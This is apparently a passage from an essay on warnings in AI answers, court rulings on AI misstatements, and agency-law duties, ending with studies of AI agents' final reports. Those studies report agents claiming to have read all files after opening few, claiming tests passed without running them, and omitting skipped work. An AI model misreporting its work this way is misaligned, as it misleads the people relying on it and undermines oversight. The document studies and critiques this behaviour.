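Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou measured in 2025 how often models added a medical disclaimer without being asked. They tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 images (500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions). They searched the outputs for phrases warning that the AI was not a substitute for professional advice. The share of answers to the written questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

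According to EMARKETER, DeepSeek's models gave no warnings, while Google's gave more than the others. The researchers did not count simple advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer. An answer that told someone with chest pain to go to a hospital at once could therefore be counted as having no disclaimer, although that advice is more useful than a reminder about the limits of AI. The large fall in disclaimers therefore does not show how often the answers left out something the patient needed to know.

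A newer test, Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, measured roughly what the earlier study left out. Between May and July 2026, the organization, which rates media and technology for families, searched Google from accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. It identified 214 mental-health prompts that clearly called for a crisis hotline or a medical referral. AI Overviews gave one for 58% of these prompts, and AI Mode, Google's more conversational search feature, did so for 77%. The general notice that AI can make mistakes did not always appear either.

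In Common Sense Media's tests, AI Overviews responded suitably to 71% of explicit statements about suicide and about half of indirect ones, but gave suitable resources for only 11% of prompts suggesting mania. The tests used young people's accounts from one part of California, and Google told Common Sense Media that it had since changed some of the responses, so the figures may not hold for adults or for today's product.

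After a series of searches that suggested an eating disorder, a tester asked about a laxative. AI Overview gave guidance on the dose, while AI Mode, given the same searches, told the tester to stop taking it and get emergency care. A general footer about possible mistakes would not have made AI Overview's answer safe, because the fact it left out was specific to this user and this drug.

Placement cannot rescue a bad warning, either. Both features sometimes recommended an eating-disorder helpline that stopped operating in 2023.

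### Warnings that readers stop noticing

A common objection to prominent warnings is that people learn to ignore them. Computer security research offers good evidence for this. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues showed people permission warnings on their phones over three weeks. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was smaller when the warnings changed in appearance.

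The objection is strongest against a notice that never varies. Besides being easy to ignore, such a notice gives the reader no way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 health answers contain a serious error:

- If all 100 carry the same warning, a reader who sees it still faces a 10% chance of error.
- If the system warns on only 15 answers and these include 8 of the 10 bad ones, the chance of error in an answer with a warning is 8/15, or about 53%. In an answer without one, it is 2/85, or about 2.4%.

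The selective warning is rarer, so people are less likely to tire of it, and it gives them a reason to act. Its weakness is that two bad answers carry no warning, and readers who rely on warnings may trust those answers too much. A system that misses about 90 of 214 cases, as AI Overviews did, would falsely reassure many readers.

A short general notice can stay in a fixed place on the screen as a fallback for errors the system misses. The space beside a claim should be for facts that change that claim. Those facts differ from one answer to the next, so readers are less likely to grow used to them.

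### Free speech and compelled statements

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, but courts let the government regulate commercial speech more. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require advertisers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. The requirement must be reasonably related to preventing deception and not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

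A required warning can be so prominent that it burdens the speaker. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a notice that California required from unlicensed pregnancy centers, partly because 29 words in as many as 13 languages could drown out a center's own short advertisement. A year later, a federal appeals court blocked a San Francisco health warning that would have covered 20% of some advertisements for sugary drinks, when evidence suggested that a smaller warning would be enough.

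A law requiring a large box above every AI answer could face the same difficulty. A warning clause next to the claim it qualifies takes up much less of the answer, so a rule about proximity may be easier to defend than a rule about size.

It is harder to settle who would judge whether the clause was necessary. "AI generated this message" is factual, and an official can check for it without evaluating the answer. A duty to state material facts would require a regulator or court to decide what an answer about a disputed treatment, or an election, should have mentioned. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object to the FTC's plan because the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Fentonmiller adds that the Supreme Court has given full First Amendment protection to video games, which are also interactive software sold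 for profit. It is unsettled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. At an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined in 2025 to hold that it does.

The objection therefore has force against a statute covering every chatbot answer on every subject. It has less force against a duty limited to paid professional reports, since securities law has long required companies to disclose material facts and lets courts decide which facts those are. Because the First Amendment restricts only the government, a buyer can write a proximity rule into a contract with an agent's supplier, and a developer can train its models to follow one.

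A warning's value to readers does not depend on whether it protects the company in court. Judges have begun to rule on that separate question. For example, a German court held Google liable for false AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

### The contract that may end in March

The 2013 guidance advises advertisers to build a qualification into the claim itself when they can. In the acquisition example, the agent can write, "Revenue should be $46 million next year, or $37 million if one contract ends in March."

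Keeping both figures in one sentence also protects the reader when the software displays only part of the report. The model that writes an answer often does not control how much of it appears on the screen. An agent could put an accurate caveat in its second paragraph, and the interface could hide that paragraph behind "Show more". A proximity rule must therefore bind both the display's designer and the agent's supplier. If the interface shows the forecast at first view, it must show the March date there too.

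If the explanation is too long to fit beside the forecast, the agent may link to the contract's terms, but the main fact has to stay next to the number. Labeling the link "assumptions" would go against the FTC staff's advice on vague labels. A label such as "Terms of the $9 million contract that may end in March" would give the buyer a reason to click.

The forecast will probably appear in the closing message, in a chart, and in the calculation of a fair price. The FTC staff advise advertisers to repeat disclosures when they repeat claims, because people reach a page by different routes. A buyer who opens the report at the chart may not have read the closing message. Repeating the whole explanation each time would add clutter, but a short form such as "$46 million ($37 million without the March contract)" fits almost anywhere. The 15% growth rate and any price based on the forecast need the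 same treatment, since both depend on that contract.

All of this assumes that the contract's future is uncertain. If the agent found a letter in which the customer had declined to renew, a caveat would not be enough, however close it stood to the forecast, and the agent would have to change the forecast itself to $37 million.

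## Three rulings on what a reader may rely on in an AI answer

When an AI answer is wrong, the company behind it can often point to something that would have alerted the reader, such as a link to the correct rule or a notice that AI makes mistakes. Courts have begun to decide whether that is a defense. A Canadian tribunal and a Munich court rejected this defense, while a court in the US state of Georgia largely accepted it.

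### A link to the correct rule

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. Before booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people traveling because of a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly said that customers who had already traveled could still claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page stating that Air Canada did not apply the policy to completed trips.

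Moffatt flew at full price, applied for the discount well within the 90 days, and did not get it. An Air Canada employee admitted in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link.

The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

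Rivers found the reliance reasonable despite the link. Air Canada had not explained why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. It had also suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which Rivers called "a remarkable submission". Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the lower fare. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

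Moffatt did some checking, phoning Air Canada on the day of the first booking to ask how large the discount would be. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule about completed trips. Someone who checks only the part of an answer that seems uncertain can easily miss an error in another part.

A small-claims decision does not bind other courts. Air Canada also defended itself poorly by relying on contract terms that it never gave to the tribunal, so Rivers did not have to weigh a clearly worded disclaimer.

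### Warnings that a journalist had seen

OpenAI's disclaimers helped it win *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT's summary included an invented accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.

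Under the Georgia test quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. The court applied this test to a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position". According to passages quoted in law professor Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses" and had received repeated disclaimers. Riehl also sat on the foundation's board and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

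OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* describes a general warning just below the box where users type. According to the lawyer Yaron Dori, ChatGPT's replies to Riehl also included warnings that it could not open the link to the complaint and had no information about the period when it was filed. Those warnings gave Riehl a reason to distrust this summary in particular. In the acquisition example, "The agent did not open these 12 contracts" would be the same kind of warning.

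*Walters* supports general notices less strongly than it first appears to, because the court did not have to decide whether the notice below the box would have been enough by itself.

The court also did not have to consider a reader who had been fooled. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) argued separately that a reasonable reader would not have believed the output and that Riehl did not believe it. Both points favored OpenAI. If Riehl had ignored the warnings and published the accusation, the court would have had to decide whether a reasonable reader's belief or Riehl's own belief mattered more.

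Walters would have lost anyway, because the court found no evidence that OpenAI had been at fault and Walters conceded that the false answer had caused no actual damage. Goldman thinks the lessons from such a weak case are limited, but adds that if disclaimers like these are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this type will fail.

### An overview complete in itself

In the Munich case, Google's autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam" when people typed a publisher's name into the search box. In January 2026, searching for the two together produced an AI Overview that opened with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, trapped customers in subscriptions, and kept changing its name. The AI had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source it listed, a law firm's warning about one of those companies, did not mention the publisher.

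The publisher and a related company asked for an interim injunction. LG München I (2026), one of Munich's regional courts, granted most of their request in case 26 O 869/26.

Google argued that the overview merely passed on other people's content. The court considered how a reasonable average user would see the text as a whole and concluded that it was Google's own statement. The overview contained a yes answer to the user's question, its own headings, instructions for readers, and connections that appeared on none of the linked pages.

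Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held Google responsible anyway. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. German courts recognize that some people read only the front page, so a publisher is liable for a false headline that makes complete sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it. The same rule applies to teasers on websites. The overview also made complete sense on its own and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The court added that if everyone had to treat overviews as unreliable and open every link, the feature would lose much of its usefulness.

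That last argument applies well beyond search. A company that sells a tool to save people reading cannot easily defend the tool's errors by saying that people should have read the originals themselves. A buyer who has to reread all 90 contracts has gained very little from the agent's review.

The court did not have to decide whether a visible warning would have helped Google, which hides its general notice on some searches behind a "Show more" button. The argument about usefulness suggests that a standard notice would not have helped much.

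Another part of the judgment suggests how easily people miss a statement. The two companies also asked the court to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions by dubious means and used debt collectors. The court refused, reasoning that neither disputed overview contained this claim and that readers could at most infer it. But the judgment reproduces both overviews, and the last sentence of the first describes a known scheme that does exactly this. The judges may have thought that the sentence described the scheme and not the publisher, though it begins with a warning that names the publisher. Or they may have overlooked it, although the text had fewer than 300 words and was the whole subject of the case.

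In June, Google said it would appeal, so the ruling was not yet final (Connor, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 2026). In its statement, Google repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify" (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

Other German courts have moved in a similar direction. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists two rulings from September 2025, one in Frankfurt that accepted such liability in principle under competition law and one in Hamburg about something a chatbot had made up. In May 2026, a court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

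### The contrary ruling in Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) took a different view of what users understand. A perfume seller had complained that AI answers in a search engine named its brands when listing cheaper imitations. The court held that a normally informed and reasonably attentive user would recognize these answers as a new format for search results. The links, excerpts and preview images made this clear, so the operator did not need to add a disclaimer.

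Commentators disagree about how far the two rulings conflict. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach as closer to how AI search works. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* calls the ruling shaky because the operator chooses the model and controls how answers look. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that the rulings don't necessarily contradict each other. The Berlin case was about trademarks and competition, and its AI answers largely matched the linked pages.

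SKW Schwarz's reading is the most convincing. The Berlin court decided that users know where the content comes from, but this does not mean they can tell when a summary departs from its sources. Someone who reads a newspaper interview knows the words came from the person interviewed, but still expects the reporter to have quoted them correctly.

### Which reader, and which warning

The four decisions compare as follows:

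| Decision | Whose understanding counted | What might have alerted the reader | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | The customer's, if it was reasonable to rely on the answer | A link to the correct rule | Did not protect the airline |
| *Walters* | That of a reasonable reader who knew what Riehl knew | General notices, and warnings about this request | Helped to protect OpenAI |
| Munich | The average user's | Links, and common knowledge that AI makes mistakes | Did not protect Google |
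| Berlin | The average user's | Links, excerpts and preview images | Showed users that the content came from other sites |

The rulings disagree about readers partly because the claimants wanted different things. Moffatt wanted compensation for one person's loss, so the tribunal looked at what that person had reasonably believed. In *Walters*, any harm depended on how Riehl, the only recipient, understood the output. The Munich publishers wanted to stop Google from showing the claims again to people nobody could identify, and a court can only treat such people as average users.

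The rulings are harder to reconcile on warnings. In Munich, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly. The Georgia court gave considerable weight to a similar idea, though it had evidence that Riehl in particular knew this. Neither *Moffatt* nor the Munich ruling supports the view that a link can make up for a specific misstatement, and *Walters* does not decide the question because Riehl had explicit warnings.

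The case for relying on general knowledge is also getting weaker. The media-law blog Inforrm pointed out in July 2026 that as people come to trust AI more, it will be harder to argue that a reasonable user would not take its output as fact. Better accuracy adds to the problem. Suppose the rate of serious errors falls from one answer in ten to one in 200. A reader would then have to check about 200 answers to find an error, instead of about ten. At some point a sensible person stops checking, although each remaining error can do as much harm as before.

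A standard based on the actual recipient has a practical flaw for agents' reports, because people forward them. The buyer's lawyer in the acquisition example may know from years of using agents that they skip files, but the bank financing the purchase may not know this. A report that is clear enough for the lawyer could therefore mislead the bank, so it is safer to ask whether the report would mislead an ordinary member of the whole audience the agent's supplier could expect.

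### How people use links and long answers

Evidence about how people use AI summaries fits the Munich court's view of readers better than Google's. *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (Pew Research Center, 2025) analyzed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of their visits to search pages with an AI summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

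If the same 1% applied to the Munich overview, about 10 of every 1,000 visits would have led to a source, and those readers would still have had to notice that the law firm's warning concerned a different company. The true rate could be higher, since many searches are trivial and people may check more carefully before accusing a company of fraud or paying it money. Pew's figures also do not refute the Berlin court's argument, which requires people to see the links but not to open them.

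An answer's length can also mislead readers. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed people AI answers to test questions and asked how likely each was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

So padding hides an important fact and may also make people less inclined to look for it. The experiments used short test questions, so a 60-page report could have a different effect, and people paid to check AI work may be harder to impress.

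The same experiments offer some support for specific warnings. People became better at judging which answers were right when the wording of each explanation matched the model's confidence in its answer, and a fixed notice cannot vary from answer to answer in this way.

None of this settles what a court should expect of a reader. If "reasonable" meant "typical", almost nobody would have to open a link, even before a large purchase, but the law would leave most people unprotected if it meant "careful".

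One way to choose is to ask who can prevent the error more easily. The LG München I judges thought that Google could compare an overview with the pages behind it. Otherwise every reader has to make the same comparison. LG Berlin II noted that the search engine generates new text for each query, so one manual check would not be enough. But software can make such comparisons. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI search impossible, but produced no evidence for this.

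The answer is even clearer for an agent, because it can list the 12 unopened contracts far more easily than the buyer can find them in the log.

### From false statements to buried ones

These cases concerned false statements, whereas a buried fact is true. The Munich court noted that companies usually have to put up with true factual claims about them, however damaging. Georgia defamation law would not provide a remedy for a true claim either. The Munich and Georgia cases were also about protecting whoever an answer describes, while a duty against burying facts protects the reader. *Moffatt* is the closest precedent, because the airline owed its duty to the reader and had to avoid misleading statements as well as untrue ones.

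Extending the rulings takes an argument in three steps:

1. A reader may take a passage that is complete in itself at face value, without opening links or searching other pages.
2. If a material qualification appears only somewhere else, this reader receives the claim without it.
3. When the claim is misleading without the qualification, the writer has misled this reader, even though every sentence in the document is true.

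The first step is the most open to attack. Someone who receives a 60-page report knows that there is more to read, and in *TSC* the Supreme Court refused to assume that shareholders would read only the bottom line. The argument is strongest for a chatbot's answer or an agent's 300-word closing message, which is much more like a front page.

It works well for two of the three facts in the acquisition example. "Revenue should grow 15% to $46 million" is misleading if the March date appears only on page 40. "The contract review found no unusual terms" suggests the agent reviewed all the contracts, when it opened only 78.

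German courts would be cautious about the second of these, since the problem is what the sentence implies. According to the Munich judgment, a court can prohibit an implied claim only if it is factual and readers are practically forced to infer it. Otherwise, speakers would have to anticipate and reject every possible inference. Readers probably are forced to infer that "the contract review" covered the contracts, but many implications are less clear.

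This caution makes sense for public speech about other people, but it makes less sense for a paid report, where a contract can set a stricter duty. If that duty covered only material facts that the agent knows or could read from its own log, the agent would not have to guess every inference a reader might draw.

The argument fails for the overwritten spreadsheet. When the agent omits the spreadsheet from its closing message, no claim about revenue or contracts becomes misleading, so only a separate duty to list changed files would require the agent to mention it.

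### When the system knows its reader

Courts developed the "reasonable reader" standard for texts that many people see. An answer that an AI system writes for one person has, strictly speaking, no average reader. The system may also have a record of that person's job, earlier questions and mistakes.

*Walters* suggests taking the recipient's knowledge into account, so a company might reasonably have its system explain less to experts. If the buyer has already acquired ten companies, the agent need not explain what a contract's termination clause is. But experts still need to be told what went wrong in a particular task. An experienced buyer knows that agents sometimes skip files, but cannot know from experience which 12 contracts this agent left unopened. Riehl's experience had the same limit, and ChatGPT's specific warnings gave him information that his experience could not.

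Earlier conversations are a harder case. Suppose the buyer told the agent about the March date three weeks ago. Under *TSC*, whether a fact is material depends partly on what the reader already knows, so the agent might treat the date as something the buyer already knows. But the buyer may have forgotten it or may not realize that the new forecast depends on it. A short reminder beside the forecast removes the doubt.

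A workable rule would require the system, at a minimum, to meet the needs of an ordinary reader. Information about a particular reader could require it to do more, but would never excuse it from stating a material fact. If the system has information that the buyer has never read a set of accounts, it should explain why losing $9 million of revenue matters, even if most buyers would understand without the explanation.

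One objection is that this gives companies a reason to avoid learning about their users, since knowledge can only add to their duties. The incentive is probably weak, because companies want that knowledge to make their products more useful. A system that knew nothing about its user would also have to meet the ordinary-reader minimum.

Personalization also makes violations harder to detect, because nobody else sees the same answer. A customer could test for them by asking an agent to write up the same work for a beginner and for an expert. The explanations may differ, but the March date, the 12 unopened contracts and the overwritten spreadsheet should be easy to find in both.

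## What coding agents leave out of their final reports

A rule against misleading claims would not require the agent in the acquisition example to mention the overwritten spreadsheet. But the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of someone else (the principal), requires a human agent to disclose material facts to the principal without being asked.

The best-known American statement of this duty is Section 8.11 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of court-made law that judges often follow. The section requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that the agent knows or should know, if the principal would want them or they are material to the agent's duties. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes it.

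The duty covers facts about the business and facts about the agent's own conduct. In *Hustad v. Drives* (1923), a Wisconsin case about the price of a farm, the court required agents to disclose every material fact about the property or business in their care. Section 2020 of the California Civil Code requires agents to use "ordinary diligence" to keep the principal informed of their acts. The contract that may end in March concerns the business, while the unopened contracts and the spreadsheet concern what the agent did or failed to do.

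The parties can agree to change this duty. *Mecklenborg v. Niehaus*, an Ohio case from 1948, quotes an earlier version of the Restatement, under which the duty applied unless the parties had agreed otherwise. An AI company could therefore try to exclude the duty in its standard terms, so a buyer would need to check them.

### Whether the duty fits an AI agent

Kolt's argument for applying the duty to AI starts from the problem economists call information asymmetry. Someone who orders a job usually knows less about how it went than the person who does it, and the gap grows as the job gets more complex. The user of an AI agent is in the same position, and may be unable to tell even afterwards whether the agent did the work properly.

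Older legal writing compared software agents to typewriters and calculators, which can be neither honest nor dishonest. Kolt considers the comparison outdated because AI systems can now withhold information strategically and tell users what they want to hear.

Kolt also notes that the Restatement's duty depends on what an agent "knows" or "should know", and that it is unclear how to establish this for an AI system. Researchers are still working out what information a model retains and whether it communicates that information accurately.

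*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes two more differences. Unlike software, a human agent agrees to work under the principal's control and can face financial or criminal penalties for misconduct. A legal duty to inform would therefore have to fall on a company, most obviously the AI agent's supplier.

The company that supplies an agent may have its own reasons to leave information out of a report. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a shopping agent finds the same item at $425 and $450, and buys it at $450 because the company has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

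For reports on finished work, the action log offers a practical way to determine what an AI knows. It records which files the agent opened and what text came back. A rule can require the final report to agree with that record, regardless of what, if anything, the model believes. A principal would not have to prove that anyone meant to hide something. *Hustad v. Drives* made human agents liable for "failure or neglect" to disclose material facts.

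### Reviews that stopped early

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* uses a similar standard in its test, OverclaimBench. An agent overclaims if its final response reports work that its own record contradicts, regardless of the agent's intent or the quality of the work it delivered.

The researchers gave 12 models five tasks, each of which required a one-page brief on a set of files:

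- the security of a billing service (100 files)
- the setup of a company's cloud infrastructure (100 files)
- whether payments software was ready for release (221 files)
- whether a collection of mathematical proofs was correct (240 files)
- what a software team should work on next (519 documents)

Every model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the first three tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. Each set of files fit in the context window of all eight commercial models, so limited context does not explain their gaps. The prompts did not pressure the agents to hide anything, and asked them to report how they had scoped their reviews.

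The researchers counted a file as opened if a single line unique to it reached the agent. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). An AI judge compared the final reports from those runs with the list of unopened files. The table shows the results, along with how often agents missed the serious defects that the researchers had planted in the files.

| What happened | Runs | Share of the 774 incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
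|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 366 | – | 32.4% |
| It missed files and admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| It missed files and did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| It missed files and claimed to have read them all | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |

The last two rows are the misleading reports, which together make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. In the most extreme example the researchers published, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full.

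A report can mislead just as badly by leaving something out. In one run of the release check, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but an agent can compile a file by running it through another program, without opening it. The agent had not opened 85 of the modules, and a reader would probably assume that it had.

A test that penalized only false statements would have ranked Grok-4.6 above Claude Opus 5, even though Grok misled readers more often. Grok falsely claimed full coverage in 9.8% of its incomplete runs and said nothing about the gap in another 65.9%, so it misled the reader in about 76%. Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 59.0% of its incomplete runs, but it never just left the gap out. Customers comparing models should therefore look at omissions as well as false claims.

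Some reports disclosed gaps very well. After one review of the proofs, Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 line by line, gave the count for each folder, and called 113 unread proofs "the main gap in what I'm telling you". A buyer who read this would know where to look next.

### What the missed defects show

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, probably in part because admissions were more common in the review of proofs, where defects were harder to detect. The bigger difference between these agents and the others is that their readers know the review is incomplete and can finish it or send it back.

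Across all 1,140 runs, agents failed to report a planted defect 1,702 times. In 993 of those cases, or 58%, the report was misleading about its coverage, so the reader had no reason to suspect anything was missing. A reliable list of the files the agent had not opened would have warned those readers.

It would not have helped with the 342 defects that agents missed after opening every file. In 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent saw less than half of the lines. A report should therefore distinguish between documents the agent read in full, those it only searched, and those it never opened.

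### Handing work to subagents

An agent can divide a long review among subagents, other AI agents that each do part of the work. The researchers tested this separately with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in 600 runs and prohibiting them in another 600.

Subagents made the reviews more thorough. The average share of files opened rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of them that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

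Customers were still better off overall. Misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%, because many more reviews were complete. False claims of full coverage fell from 34.5% of all runs to 16.3%, while reports that failed to mention a gap in coverage rose slightly, from 11.5% to about 14%, so omissions made up a larger share of the misleading reports that remained.

The experiment does not show why the final reports left out the skipped files. The main agent may never have learned which files its subagents skipped. The researchers combined everything the agents had read into one record, so they cannot rule this out. The "should know" part of the Restatement's duty would cover this case, because an agent that hands out 90 contracts to subagents can ask them to list the ones they did not read.

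### How far the results apply

OverclaimBench warns against treating 67.9% as a general rate. The researchers used only five tasks, and made them demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. Newer models, such as GPT-6, were not tested and may behave differently from those that were, such as GPT-5.6.

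The AI judge is another possible source of error. The researchers had it classify each of the 774 reports eight times, and it gave the same answer all eight times for 91.1% of them. That shows the judge is consistent, though people might still disagree with it. Most of the variation was between silence and a false claim, which would not affect the total for misleading reports.

The acquisition example shares the features of these tasks that matter most: many documents, important facts scattered among them, and a reader who sees only the summary.

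### Why most actions have to go unmentioned

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The agents took 355,942 logged actions. On average, a final report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session.

The reports covered a small share of the agents' actions mostly because they made few claims about long sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover no more than 4 of 59 actions, or 6.8%. The average share was a little higher because some sessions were very short.

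The same rule also undercounts what a good summary covers. "The agent read 78 contracts" may describe 78 actions, but the rule would count it as covering only one.

A report that mentioned everything would be worse. At ten words per action, the acquisition agent would need 14,000 words to describe its 1,400 actions, and only ten of those words would be about the overwritten spreadsheet. The Supreme Court warned about such an avalanche of trivial information in *TSC*.

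The share of actions left out is also only weakly related to whether the work was sound. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, that share was only about 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions. A test of final reports should therefore check which actions are missing, not how many.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried a more direct measure, the share of claims that the log did not support. They used an AI model to judge the claims that simple matching rules could not settle, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67% of those claims, while the researchers accepted only 36%. Their verdicts matched on 56% of the claims, little better than chance. The researchers reported that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported but drew no conclusions from that figure. They think the true share is probably higher because the model accepted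 too many claims.

Some of the claims that failed the human check were easy to refute. In one report, the agent said that all tests had passed, though it had searched through the test files but never run them. In another, the agent said it had uploaded its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log had no record of an upload.

### Reports that follow the plan

Many agents write a plan before they start. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan, the log and the final report from 2,327 sessions to sequences of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and compared them. The reports resembled the log when agents kept to their plans, but resembled the plan instead the further agents departed from it.

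If this is right, a final report is least reliable when something unexpected has happened. A buyer might approve a plan to read every contract and then receive a report written as though the agent had read them all, when it had not.

The evidence for this drift is weaker than it looks because part of the pattern is built into the measure. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so the report cannot resemble the plan more closely than it resembles the log. Only sessions in which the agent departed from the plan can show drift. The comparison is also coarse, because each report has about four claims and there are six types of action. Across all 2,327 sessions, 38.7% of reports were closer to the plan than to the log.

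The result is still a good reason to make agents list their departures. It does not show how often reports describe planned steps as though the agent had carried them out.

### Real work, overstated results

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examines more closely what the false claims were about. Its researchers used the same collection of sessions, so the two studies are not independent. They checked 435 final reports against the logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2%).

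They also classified 339 such claims from cases where a user had objected and the agent had then admitted the problem. In 69.3% of the claims, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Agents had often done real work. For example, one agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the changes to the wrong place, so the user's request was unfinished.

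Sorting out a false claim took users 4.3 more messages on average, and a median of about six minutes of recorded agent time. These figures cover only problems that users noticed. A buyer who doesn't notice one may pay the wrong price for a company.

The researchers suggest that a claim of completion should include the version of the work it refers to, the conditions under which the agent checked it, the record that supports it, and what remains unchecked. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin (an add-on program) against a simulated version of the software it was meant for, then assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it did not. The researchers' improved wording still reports the successful test but adds that startup in the real software "remains to be checked".

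### Four facts to state first

A final report cannot mention every action, so a duty to inform has to select. The evidence supports a short list of facts that should come before any detail:

1. **Work the agent did not do.** The report gives the number of items the agent skipped and says where to find their names.
2. **Departures from instructions.** This includes departures from a plan that the principal approved.
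3. **Actions that are impossible or hard to undo.** If there is a deadline for reversing one, the report gives it.
4. **Outcomes the agent did not verify.** The report states what the agent checked and what it only expects to be true.

Users complain of similar problems. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 descriptions of agent failures from Reddit posts. In 32% of these descriptions, the agent ignored an explicit instruction, departed from the expected course of the work or went beyond the task. In another 10.3%, the agent reported actions it never took, and in 4.2% it took consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking. People who post on Reddit choose what to complain about, so these shares do not measure how often each failure occurs.

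Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate such failures. Users generally expected the types they considered more severe to be harder to notice. Some raters had never experienced the failure and had to imagine it, so this is evidence about expectations. It is still consistent with the spreadsheet example, since the buyer would have no reason to open the file.

The list of irreversible actions should usually be short. In the study of 5,851 sessions, only 1,148 actions (0.3% of the total, or about one for every five sessions) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting whole folders. The pattern would have missed an overwritten spreadsheet, so the true number is higher, but listing them would still add very little to most reports.

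An agent needs to list only the material departures from its instructions at the top of its report. Listing 40 trivial ones there could bury a material one.

### Making silence and vagueness harder

If a report must contain a line for each of the four facts, an agent with nothing to disclose has to write "none". Under this rule, each of the 213 silent reports in OverclaimBench would have had to contain either an admission or a false statement that a checker could compare with the log.

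Requiring an agent to state how many files it left unopened does not ensure that the number is correct. The agents in OverclaimBench had already been asked how they scoped their reviews, and 409 of their reports still contained a false claim. It would be safer for the software running the agent to count the unopened files and insert the number in the report.

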